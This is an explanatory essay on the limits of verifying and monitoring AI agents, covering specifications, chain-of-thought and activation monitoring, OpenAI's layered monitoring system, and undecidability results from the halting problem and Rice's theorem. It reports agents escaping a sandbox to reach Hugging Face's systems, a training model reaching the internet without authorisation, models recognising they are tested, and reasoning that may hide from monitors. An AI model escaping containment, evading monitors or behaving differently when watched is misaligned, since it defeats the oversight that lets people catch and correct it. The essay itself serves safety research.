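# What one AI system can and cannot verify about another: undecidability, formal verification and AI monitoring

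## What does it mean for one AI system to check another?

One automated system can check another through verification or monitoring. A *verifier* is a procedure that tries to prove that a system meets a stated requirement, or that checks a proof produced elsewhere. A *monitor* judges what a system does and can raise an alarm or block an action. The system being checked is the *target*. It may be an ordinary program, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training), or an *agent* (a language model that can use software tools to act as well as write).

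Checking AI systems has become pressing because agents now send email, move money and edit files, and some of these actions are irreversible. Agents can also work faster and for longer than a person can follow, so developers give much of the checking to other programs, many of which are also language models. How far anyone can trust such a check depends partly on engineering and partly on mathematics. Computability theory studies what any procedure can work out, formal verification is the practice of proving properties of programs, and statistics deals with checks that are sometimes wrong.

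### An assistant with three rules

Take an assistant that reads a user's mail and acts through two tools, one for sending email and one for making payments. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of the rules that a program can impose on agents, follows an assistant of this kind, though his rules differ a little from these:

- The cap rule: the assistant never pays out more than $500 in a day.
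- The secrecy rule: no outgoing message ever depends on a secret, such as a password or an unannounced merger that the assistant has come across in the user's mail.
- The confirmation rule: after every payment, the assistant eventually sends a confirmation.

Together the rules form a *specification*, a precise statement of what the target must or must not do. Even the cap rule isn't precise until someone decides which clock determines when the day ends and whether a refund frees up room under the cap. In Ray's version, a trusted clock stamps each transfer with its day, and the cap applies to each recipient separately.

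The rules differ in how a violation can be detected. If the assistant pays $300 in the morning and $250 in the afternoon, the afternoon payment breaks the cap rule, and nothing the assistant does later can undo the violation. The cap rule is a *safety property*, a technical term that need not involve danger. A safety property requires that something never happens, so any violation shows up in a finite stretch of behaviour. The confirmation rule is a *liveness property*, which requires that something eventually happens. No finite stretch of behaviour can show a violation of it, because an assistant that has gone a month without confirming a payment might still confirm it tomorrow. If the user changes the rule to "confirm within an hour", it becomes a safety property.

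The secrecy rule fits neither description. Suppose the user's firm is about to buy a rival, and the assistant answers a request for a meeting with "Tuesday" if the deal is on and "Thursday" if it is off. Neither answer contains the secret or looks suspicious by itself. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing two runs set up identically except for the secret and finding that the messages differ. Ray's assistant instead has a narrower rule that it may not email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. This rule is easier to apply because it concerns single messages, but it still requires a judgement about what counts as personal information, while the cap rule requires only addition.

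### A wrong rule and a broken rule

People often confuse a specification that fails to capture what its writers want with a target that fails to meet its specification. An assistant that pays $499 to a fraudster every day obeys the cap rule. Whoever wrote the rule did not anticipate fraud, but no check has failed. By contrast, an assistant that pays the user's $600 rent with the user's approval breaks the rule, although nobody minds.

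In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies of language-model agents, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) separate writing specifications from checking an agent's plan against them, and they regard the writing as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. These figures deserve little weight, since they come from a single benchmark and the reviewers give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty. But whatever the exact rate, a correct proof that a plan follows a mistranslated rule gives false assurance, because the plan may still break the rule that was intended.

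Computability theory and formal verification concern only whether a target meets a given specification. Their impossibility results therefore hold even when the specification is perfect. Proving that a system meets its specification also doesn't show that the specification is a good one.

### When the check takes place

A check can come before the target runs, during each action, or after the fact. Before the assistant runs, someone can read its code and try to prove that it will keep the cap rule. Its developer can help by supplying a *certificate*, which is finite evidence for a claim, such as a fully worked proof, that a simple procedure can check. The developer can also try the assistant on invented inboxes and watch what it does. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet, so test results are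 only proxies for its behaviour in use. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test itself, heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which is surprising because one would expect them to behave best when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests kept some value for comparing models.

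A check during the run can examine each action before it takes effect. Ray calls a monitor that does this a *gate*. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate allows it, blocks it or replaces it with another action. The gate can enforce the cap rule by keeping a running total, without predicting what the assistant will do. But it must decide before the assistant can continue, using only what has happened so far.

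A check after the fact can take longer and use the record of the whole run, but by then the money has gone, so the check can only limit the damage and prevent the next payment. There is no sharp line between checking during a run and checking after the fact. A monitor that reviews a week-long run once an hour will be too late to block most individual payments, but it can still stop the run.

### What the check can read

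A checker has the fullest access when it can read the target's code or, for a neural network, its *weights*, the numbers set by training that determine how the network responds to any input. In principle, all of the target's behaviour follows from its code or weights, though billions of numbers are far harder to read than a program written by a person. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it handles a particular input. Developers can train a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect activation patterns that tend to accompany misbehaviour.

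Many current language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text, called the *chain of thought*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this text can reveal things that the actions alone would not. For example, an agent tricked by instructions planted in a web page may write "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", while the payment record shows only a transfer. They add that on hard tasks, a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point, because a Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, can perform only a limited number of computation steps in sequence before it produces its next piece of text.

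Korbak and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may look harmless while incriminating reasoning stays in the activations, and that further training may push the text away from readable English. Later evidence supports their worry that this kind of access is fragile. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* includes a statement, evidently by OpenAI, reporting a decrease in the monitorability of its model GPT-6 Astra. According to the statement, similar declines in later generations would soon significantly reduce confidence that present monitors can detect many forms of misbehaviour.

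With the narrowest access, the monitor receives only the system's actions, which here are the emails and payments. That is enough to check the cap rule but not the secrecy rule, because a single "Tuesday" doesn't show whether the system has broken it.

### How one developer uses models to monitor models

OpenAI tightened its monitoring in the summer of 2026, after agents in its research environment escaped their sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain them) and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer,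 an investigative agent and an automated investigation), followed by human responders.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a news account of that post, describes what each layer does. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. The activity they flag, plus a random 5% of the rest, goes to the reviewer, an AI model that reads the target's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. The most advanced training runs and internal use of Codex, the company's coding agent, skip the probes, and the reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. If the reviewer flags something, another agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can write and run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a last automated stage compares the target's own transcript with network logs and other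 outside records.

Much of this checking therefore happens after the action, and its value depends on speed. When OpenAI replayed the record of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. The designers already knew about that incident, so a live case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a way onto the internet from an environment without authorised access. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* pairs the monitors with sandboxes during research and alignment tests for models in internal use.

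### What makes a check a good one

A check is *sound* if it never approves a target that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every target that satisfies it. For example, a verifier might approve an assistant only if every payment in its code goes through a counter that correctly refuses anything above $500 a day. This verifier is sound for the cap rule but incomplete, because it rejects a harmless assistant that has no counter and can only ever pay one $10 subscription. A test that runs the assistant through a thousand invented days and approves it if it never overspends is complete, because every compliant assistant passes. The test is unsound, however, because an assistant that passes may overspend on a day the test left out. It is easy to achieve only one of these properties, since a check that rejects everything is sound and a check that approves everything is complete.

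The same ideas apply to a gate, which checks the actions within a run. A sound gate, in Ray's terms, lets no violation through, whatever the assistant proposes. His counterpart to completeness is transparency, which requires that the gate never block or alter anything in a compliant run.

A monitor that judges whether an email contains personal information will make mistakes, and two rates describe how often. The *miss rate* is the share of violations that the monitor lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant actions that it flags or blocks. Suppose the assistant sends 1,000 emails, 10 of which leak personal information, and the monitor flags 8 of those 10 along with 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is about 5%. Yet 50 of its 58 alarms are false, because harmless emails are so much more common.

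Ray defines both rates as probabilities under a stated distribution of situations, so they can change when the assistant begins to send different emails. A miss rate of zero in a test is therefore a weaker guarantee than soundness, which covers every case. Rates for single actions are also a poor guide to how a whole task turns out. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions, in which the checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

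### Algorithms, and questions that they can settle

Working out what any possible check could achieve requires a definition of a procedure. An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions so exact that following them takes no judgement, such as the method of long division. A program is an algorithm in a form that a machine can execute. A *universal computer* is a machine that can carry out any algorithm, given a description of it as input. The mathematician Alan Turing described one in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory. Since programs can be used as input, one program can read another, simulate it and compute facts about it. Whether some program can tell, for any given assistant, if that assistant will overspend is therefore a mathematical question with a definite answer.

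A question about a family of cases is *decidable* if some procedure answers it correctly for every case in finite time. "Does this record of payments exceed $500 on any day?" is decidable because a procedure can add up each day's payments in any finite record and compare the totals with $500. If a question is undecidable, no single procedure can do this for every case, but someone may still find a proof about one particular assistant.

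A weaker demand is that a property be *confirmable*, meaning that some procedure eventually answers yes for everything that has the property and never answers yes for anything that lacks it, though it may run forever on the latter. Suppose we want to know whether an assistant program, given a fixed supply of incoming mail, will ever overspend. We can run the program and keep a tally. If the assistant overspends, the tally eventually shows it and the answer is yes. If it never does, the run goes on, and the lack of an answer never establishes that the assistant won't overspend later. A cleverer procedure can do better on many assistants, but theorems by Turing and the logician Henry Gordon Rice show that no procedure can settle the question for all of them. These are *worst-case results*, which concern the hardest possible target and by themselves give no information about typical ones.

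## Why can no program decide, for every other program, whether it will misbehave?

No procedure can tell, for every assistant, whether it will overspend. The proof starts from the simpler question of whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops (halts) or runs forever. Many cases are easy. A program without loops always halts, and a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction never does.

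*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) describes two natural ways to try to decide whether any given program halts. The first is to simulate the program for a million steps and conclude that it never halts if it is still running, but some programs halt at step 1,000,001. The second is to watch for the program to return to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and the same next instruction. A repeated state proves that the program will loop forever, because the same state always leads to the same next step. But some programs run forever without repeating a state, such as one that keeps writing symbols into fresh memory.

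An impossibility proof has to rule out every method at once, including methods that nobody has thought of. It does so by supposing that a method exists and deriving a contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a procedure D that takes the text of any program and any input, always finishes, and outputs "yes" if the program halts on that input and "no" if it doesn't.
2. Write a program called Contrary, whose input is the text of some program. Contrary uses D to find out whether that program halts when it receives its own text as input. If D outputs "yes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If D outputs "no", Contrary stops.
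3. Run Contrary on Contrary's own text. If D outputs "yes", meaning that Contrary halts here, Contrary loops forever. If D outputs "no", Contrary halts. D is wrong either way.

If D existed, we could write Contrary in a few lines, so the false assumption must be that D exists. For any program offered as D, we can write a matching Contrary on which that program either answers wrongly or never answers. Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) re-examines that attribution.

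Contrary receives its own text as input, but a program can also obtain its own text without being given it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved this in general with his recursion theorem. Several arguments below use programs that examine themselves.

If a program halts, we can confirm that by running it and waiting. Suppose some procedure could also confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. We could then alternate steps of the program and the procedure until either the program halted or the procedure confirmed that it never would. This would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. So no such procedure exists, and nearly everything that follows depends on this fact.

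### From halting to misbehaviour

A *reduction* shows that no program can detect misbehaviour perfectly, because such a detector would also solve the halting problem. For any computation C (a program together with its input), we can write an assistant that first runs C in isolation, without access to email or payments, and then, if C halts, pays $600 to a stranger. This assistant breaks the cap rule exactly when C halts.

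Suppose a verifier could decide, from the text of any assistant, whether that assistant will ever break the cap rule. We could then learn whether C halts by writing the assistant just described and giving its text to the verifier, without running the assistant. Since no procedure decides halting for every C, no such verifier exists.

The isolation matters. If C could make payments itself, the assistant might overspend even though C never halts, and the verifier's answer would reveal nothing about halting. Evans meets the same difficulty in his proof that no program can recognise every computer virus. He solves it by redirecting everything that C writes to a temporary copy of the file system, which is then destroyed. (His final formula negates the detector's answer. That is a slip, because his constructed program acts as a virus exactly when C halts.)

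### Rice's theorem

The reduction is not specific to money. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to any property of programs that meets two conditions. The property must be *behavioural*, meaning that if two programs compute the same function, either both have the property or neither does. Two programs compute the same function if, on every input, they either give the same output or both run forever. The property must also be *non-trivial*, meaning that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. For any such property, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program in a universal language (one that can express any algorithm), whether the program has the property.

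The proof generalizes the reduction. Let Silent be a program that runs forever on every input and never outputs anything. Suppose first that Silent lacks the property, and choose a program Q that has it. For any computation C, write a program that runs C without output and then behaves exactly like Q. If C halts, the new program computes the same function as Q, so it has the property. If C never halts, the new program computes the same function as Silent, so it lacks the property. A procedure that decided the property would therefore decide halting. If Silent has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property, and any procedure that decides one also decides the other.

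Rice's theorem concerns a program's inputs and outputs, but an assistant also takes actions while it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026), a preprint on programs that AI agents submit for approval, shows that the theorem's argument also applies to these actions. Two programs then count as behaving alike if they perform the same visible actions in the same order on every input.

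Facts about a program's text fall outside the theorem. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of a machine whose description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check by counting. Whether an assistant's code contains a call to the payment tool is also a fact about its text. This fact is useful because an assistant with no such call and no other route to the money can't overspend. It isn't behavioural, because two assistants can act identically even if one of them contains the call in code that never runs. The property "halts within 1,000 steps" isn't behavioural either, since a fast and a slow program can compute the same function, and we can decide it by running the program for 1,000 steps.

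Some questions outside Rice's theorem are also undecidable. Whether a program ever reaches a given line of its code isn't a behavioural question in Rice's sense, but a direct reduction from the halting problem shows that it is undecidable. If the line comes just after an arbitrary computation, the program reaches it exactly when that computation halts.

*On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (2014) shows how much more a general procedure can learn from a program's text than from watching it run. The paper deals with programs that compute infinite objects, such as endless sequences of digits. For these, having the program is exactly as useful to a general procedure as having a description of the object plus an upper bound on the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program's own length is such a bound, since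 the shortest program can't be longer. A person who reads one particular program may still learn a great deal, but no method that works on every program can use more than this.

### From computer viruses to AI alignment

Security researchers ran into the problem decades before AI researchers did. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a procedure D could recognise every virus, which he defined as a program that infects other programs with copies of itself. He then wrote a "contradictory virus" that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D classifies it as harmless. D is wrong either way, because the program spreads if D classifies it as harmless and infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus.

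Any given virus can be caught by some detector. Cohen's own sample virus marked each infected file with 1234567 as its first line, so a detector could find it by looking for that line. But an attacker who knew about the detector could change the line to 123456, and every other detector also has some virus that evades it. Cohen suggested accepting false alarms, and even some missed viruses, in order to catch a large number of them.

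In a later version, *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) claimed that detection is undecidable whether the check is made before a program runs or while it runs. A monitor that watches every file can see an infection when it happens, but Cohen's difficulty was to tell whether the infection is legitimate. A compiler, which translates code into executable form, meets his definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether the result is harmful depends on the code that the compiler receives, so the monitor must again judge a program from its text.

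Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the reduction to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their program, HaltHarm, runs an arbitrary computation and, if that computation halts, runs a routine that harms humans. So no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. They define containment as disabling a program if it would harm humans and allowing it otherwise, and conclude that no procedure can do this.

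The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support the paper's broader claim that total containment is impossible in principle. Under the paper's definition, a controller must stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that refuses to run anything prevents all harm, and so does one that runs only programs it has proved harmless, but neither meets the definition. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence can simulate any computation and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. These assumptions don't make harm depend on an undecidable question, because a computer that can run any program still can't overspend if it has no connection to a bank.

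They make two further claims that go beyond the proof. One is that a checker would have to simulate the superintelligence. The theorem covers every method of checking, so it doesn't show that simulation is necessary. The other is that, at best, the checker's error rate will be arbitrarily small but still positive. The proof doesn't establish any error rate. A checker can avoid wrong answers by declining to answer, and one that does make mistakes might make them only on programs that nobody ever submits.

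In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to alignment, the question of whether an AI system pursues the objectives its designers intended. They assume a function that correctly marks any output as acceptable or unacceptable for a given input, and ask whether a verifier can determine if a model's outputs are acceptable on every input. Their counterexample is a model that runs the verifier on itself, then gives an unacceptable output if the verifier approves the model and an acceptable one otherwise.

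Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are rephrasing established theorems, but they add an emphasis on the word "arbitrary". Since no verifier can handle every model that someone might bring to it, they argue, developers should build models from parts with proven properties. That advice is reasonable, but the proof has a small gap. It assumes that a program stuck in an endless simulation lacks the property in question. Such a program behaves like Silent, which never outputs anything unacceptable and so may well count as aligned. Arguing about the opposite property, as in the proof of Rice's theorem, closes the gap. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), also lists "does this AI ever reach a certain internal state?" among the questions that Rice's theorem covers, but internal states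 aren't behaviour in Rice's sense, so that question needs its own reduction.

### Confirming a violation and confirming compliance

All three of the assistant's rules are undecidable, but they are not equally hard to check. Pérez-Acle compares them by imagining a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each entry needs a certificate that a procedure can check in finite time. If a class of programs has an exact rulebook, then membership in the class is confirmable, because the gatekeeper can try possible certificates one after another until one passes. Conversely, if some procedure confirms membership, the number of steps it takes can serve as the certificate.

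Violations of the cap rule are confirmable, and the certificate is the number of steps after which the assistant overspends. Compliance is not confirmable, because the assistant that carries out C and then pays $600 complies exactly when C never halts. A procedure that confirmed compliance for every compliant assistant would therefore also confirm, for every C that never halts, that it never halts, which is impossible.

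The secrecy rule fails on both sides. Suppose again that the secret is whether the user's firm is about to buy a rival. An outsider sees the assistant's messages and their order, but not how long they take.

- Compliance: an assistant carries out C and, if C halts, answers "Tuesday" if the deal is on and "Thursday" if it is off. It keeps the secret exactly when C never halts, so no procedure can confirm compliance in every case.
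- Violation: an assistant answers "Tuesday" at once if the deal is on. If the deal is off, it carries out C first and answers "Tuesday" only when C halts. If C halts, both runs contain the same message and the secret is safe. If C never halts, one run contains a message and the other contains none, which is a leak. Confirming every leak would therefore mean confirming that computations never halt.

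Some leaks are still easy to confirm, such as when one run produces "Tuesday" and the other "Thursday". Leaks are harder to confirm when one run stays silent, because nobody can distinguish an assistant that will never answer from one that is merely slow. Whether a leak can be confirmed also depends on what the outsider can observe. If the outsider has an exact clock, the delay is itself a leak, and any difference between the runs shows up after a finite time. Violations can then be confirmed, as they can for the cap rule.

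The confirmation rule, that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, is another rule for which neither violations nor compliance are confirmable. An assistant that makes one payment, runs C, and sends the confirmation only when C halts breaks the rule exactly when C never halts, so violations aren't confirmable. A second assistant makes an endless series of small payments. After payment n, it runs C for n steps and sends a confirmation unless C has halted by then. If C never halts, the assistant confirms every payment. If C halts at step 40, payment 40 and all later ones go unconfirmed. This assistant complies exactly when C never halts, so compliance isn't confirmable either. The second construction needs infinitely many payments because, with only one, we could confirm compliance by waiting for the confirmation.

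These rules also differ in how hard they are to decide. A device that always answered the halting problem correctly would settle the cap rule, since we could use it to check whether a search for overspending ever halts. Pérez-Acle proves that even this device would not settle his versions of the secrecy and confirmation rules, each of which in effect requires answering infinitely many halting questions at once.

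### What finite evidence can establish

The *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, a classical refinement of Rice's theorem, explains these failures. A program's behaviour can be treated as a table of inputs and outputs, possibly infinite, with gaps where the program never answers. If a behavioural property is confirmable, then a program has the property exactly when some finite part of its table has it. This is roughly because a procedure that outputs "yes" does so after a finite time, when it can have tried the program on only finitely many inputs.

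Pérez-Acle extends this from outputs to visible actions. In his version, a class of programs is confirmable exactly when some procedure can list finite records of behaviour such that a program belongs to the class if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. So once a program's behaviour has matched a listed record, nothing it does later can remove it from the class.

This gives a quick test for each rule. A record that shows payments above $500 in one day proves that the assistant has broken the cap rule, and no later action changes that. Compliance fails the test for all three rules. An assistant that does nothing complies with each of them, and any other assistant does everything the idle one does and possibly more, so if we could confirm compliance, every assistant would have to comply. Violations of the secrecy rule fail the test because an assistant that sends "Tuesday" only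 when the deal is on becomes compliant if it also sends "Tuesday" when the deal is off. Violations of the confirmation rule fail it because a late confirmation can always arrive. Pérez-Acle's own version of that rule requires an answer to every request, so the idle assistant breaks it. Compliance with that version still fails the test, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

A program's compliance with some rules can be confirmed. Pérez-Acle's examples include a rule that a program must publish a signed statement before it acts, and he advises people who need universal, checkable guarantees to write rules of this form. But such a rule requires the program to do something visible, and the prohibitions that people most want to enforce on AI agents usually can't be rewritten that way.

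### A program whose safety is an open mathematical question

A program can be short and easy to read even though nobody knows whether it is safe. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Nobody has proved or refuted this. Pérez-Acle uses Goldbach's conjecture to construct a program that we can adapt to the assistant. The assistant goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on. For each one it tries all pairs of smaller primes, which takes a finite time. If it ever finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes, it pays $600 to a stranger.

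The assistant obeys the cap rule exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, so the assistant will pass any test of realistic length. A long enough run will expose the violation if the conjecture is false, but no run can establish that the assistant is safe if it is true. In that case, a verifier could certify the assistant only by proving the conjecture.

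Pérez-Acle ran a version of this program under time limits from 10 to a million steps. Every test classified it as permitted, including the longest, which covered the even numbers up to 2,000,004. As a control, he built a similar program around the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. The test can therefore detect misbehavior, but only within its time limit.

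A procedure that decided the cap rule for every program would settle Goldbach's conjecture, and any other conjecture that a single counterexample would refute, without any new mathematical idea. The Goldbach program doesn't prove undecidability, though, because it is a single program and a mathematician may settle the conjecture one day.

### The safe program that a rulebook leaves out

A gatekeeper might give up on completeness and settle for a sound rulebook, but every such rulebook leaves out some safe program. To show this, we can take any sound rulebook for the cap rule and write an assistant that searches all possible certificates for one that gets this same assistant approved. The assistant pays $600 if it finds one and does nothing until then.

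If the rulebook approved the assistant, the search would find the certificate and the assistant would overspend. A sound rulebook never approves a violator, so it doesn't approve this assistant. The search therefore runs forever without finding a certificate, and the assistant is safe because it never pays anyone. The rulebook can't certify this, but we can know it because we are relying on the rulebook's soundness, a fact from outside the rulebook. Gödel's incompleteness theorems use a similar step.

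The omitted assistant's code consists of the rulebook's checking procedure and a fixed amount of code for the search and the self-reference, so if the checking procedure is n bits long, the assistant is n bits plus a constant. For small rulebooks, the constant makes up most of the length. Pérez-Acle built one such program for each of four simple certifiers, which were 64 to 409 characters long, and the fixed part added 938 to 949 characters. No certifier approved the program built against it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden action within 100,000 steps.

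Adding the omitted assistant as a special case doesn't make the rulebook complete, because the enlarged rulebook is still sound and therefore omits another assistant. Every sound rulebook for the cap rule omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, someone could add them as a list and get an exact rulebook, which can't exist.

Pérez-Acle extends the construction to both sides of the secrecy and response rules. As written, his program for compliance with the response rule answers a request only after an unsuccessful search for a certificate. Such a search never ends, so the program would never answer. Limiting the search to the first n certificates when the program handles request n fixes the proof.

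The omitted program has no practical use. The theorem proves that every rulebook, however long, leaves out at least one program, but it doesn't estimate how many useful programs a well-designed rulebook would leave out.

### What has been proved

No procedure can always finish and correctly determine, for every program in a universal language, whether the program will ever perform a given forbidden action. The same holds for every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. The procedure can read the program's code and run it for any length of time, so the obstacle isn't a lack of information.

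The impossibility applies to a whole family of questions, one for each program. Every verifier fails on some program, but that program can differ between verifiers, and no single program must make them all fail. A single question about one program, such as whether the Goldbach assistant will ever overspend, has a yes-or-no answer. A trivial procedure that always outputs that answer is correct, even if nobody knows which procedure it is. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* is therefore too loose in calling the evaluation of "a Turing-complete AGI" undecidable. One fixed program can give rise to an undecidable problem, as HaltHarm does, but only when the question covers infinitely many inputs. Real AI systems are also finite, which raises a separate objection.

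The theorems rule out a verifier that is always correct, but they allow one that sometimes declines to answer. An example is the verifier described earlier, which approves an assistant only if every payment goes through a correct counter. It is sound and always finishes. The theorems also allow a verifier that is wrong about some programs, and they don't determine how often it must be wrong on the programs it actually checks.

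Randomness doesn't help if the verifier must be reliable on every program. Suppose a verifier flips coins and, for every program, gives the right answer with a probability of at least two thirds. Pérez-Acle shows how to turn it into a verifier that is always correct. The new verifier simulates the old one on all possible sequences of coin flips, for longer and longer runs, and adds up the probability of each answer. The right answer's total eventually passes one half, while the wrong answer's never exceeds one third, so the new verifier waits until one total passes one half and gives that answer. This would decide the undecidable question, so the coin-flipping verifier can't exist.

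## Do these theorems apply to real AI systems, which are finite?

The impossibility proofs cover every program in a universal language, running with unlimited memory and time. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant will overspend has only one program to check, and it runs on a computer with finite memory. Critics of the proofs have argued that engineers only need to check particular programs, and that a long enough search can answer any question about a finite machine.

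### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Popular accounts presented the paper by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues as a proof that nobody can build complex AI systems without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge disputed this in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* observes that similar reasoning would make all programs unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and engineers have proved far larger pieces of software correct, including an operating system. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

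The objection is correct. CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and that engineers almost never have to worry about whether their programs halt.

The usual reply is that a capable agent can run programs other than its own. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs as subroutines, and coding agents now routinely write and run code. An assistant that runs any script emailed to its user is one particular program, but whether it will overspend depends on the script, which can be any program.

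CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved aren't arbitrary, so even an AI that outdid humans at every ordinary task wouldn't need to do so. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any algorithm, but we don't regard people as unpredictable in principle, because they choose their calculations for reasons. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* points to programming languages such as Coq, which accept only programs that are certain to halt. Writing its code in one of these would be a milder restriction on an agent.

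CSER's answer is out of date as a description of today's agents, because running newly written code is much of what makes them useful, but it is still good design advice. If the scripts can reach the payment tool only through a counter that blocks spending above $500 a day, the assistant keeps the cap rule whatever it runs. If the scripts can use the tool freely, the assistant isn't safe on every input, because a one-line script can pay $600. The undecidable question comes up only when someone wants to give scripts free use of the tool and also sort the safe scripts from the unsafe ones, so developers can often avoid having to answer it.

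CSER's argument concerns only what is possible in principle. CSER accepts that real AI systems may be complex enough to have consequences that nobody foresees.

### Why a neural network always stops and an agent may not

One pass through a neural network consists of a fixed list of additions, multiplications and simple functions. Each takes a limited time, so the pass always ends. Melo and colleagues conclude that compliance is decidable for a single pass, because a verifier can try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits and judge each output. Nobody could finish this for a language model, since one that reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

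An agent calls the network repeatedly. The model produces one token per pass, and a loop feeds each token back in until the model produces a marker that ends the text. The model may never produce this marker, so developers limit the number of tokens. A second loop reads the finished text, carries out any tool calls in it and returns the results to the model as new input. If this outer loop ends only when the model outputs a message that the task is complete, it may run forever. Some researchers lengthen the loops on purpose. Melo and colleagues mention a method, used with the reasoning model s1, that replaces the model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait" so that the model continues.

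A step limit makes it decidable whether an agent overspends on a given input. If a counter outside the model stops the agent after T steps, we can run the agent to that limit to find out. The counter has to cover everything the agent starts, including programs it launches and later sessions that use its notes. It also has to stop the agent, because a check that ends at step T while the agent keeps running will miss any later violation.

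Melo and colleagues go further and write that ensuring that a system halts also makes its other properties decidable. This is true only if one limit on running time covers all inputs. We can adapt Pérez-Acle's counterexample to the assistant. On receiving a number n, the assistant runs some computation C for n steps and pays $600 to a stranger if C has halted by then. The assistant halts on every input, but it complies on every input exactly when C never halts, which no procedure can decide for every C. A single limit of T steps makes compliance decidable, because the assistant can read only a limited amount of input in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to try. The claim by Melo and colleagues holds for inputs of fixed size, which they assume in their discussion of neural networks.

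They also propose giving the agent a goal that makes it stop. The agent would subtract a penalty from every reward, and the penalty would grow with running time until it exceeded any reward the agent could earn. Unlike an external counter, which works whatever goal the agent pursues, this method makes the agent halt only if it pursues the goal its designers wrote down, and the check was supposed to determine whether it does.

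### What the proofs about transformers assume

Several papers prove that idealised transformers are *Turing-complete*, meaning that they can carry out any algorithm. Rice's theorem would then apply to these networks as well as to the code they write. But *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) acknowledges that deployed language models aren't strictly Turing-complete, because they have a fixed context window (the amount of text they can take in at once) and store numbers with finite precision.

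A model with a fixed context window and fixed precision, and with no storage except its own text, can be in only finitely many states, but being able to run every algorithm requires memory that can grow without limit. A proof of Turing-completeness must therefore let either the text or the numerical precision grow as far as the computation requires. It must also allow any number of passes, because one pass over a text of given length performs a limited number of operations. For deployed models, Agarwal instead relies on the fact that exact checking of even simple networks can take impractically long.

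A model's own computing power matters less once it has tools. An agent that can write files and run Python can start any program, regardless of what its network could compute alone, so it is as universal as an ordinary laptop.

### Why finite does not mean feasible

A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and runs for 2ᵐ steps without overspending, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it is looping and will never overspend. Even a rule containing the word "never" is therefore decidable for a machine of known size.

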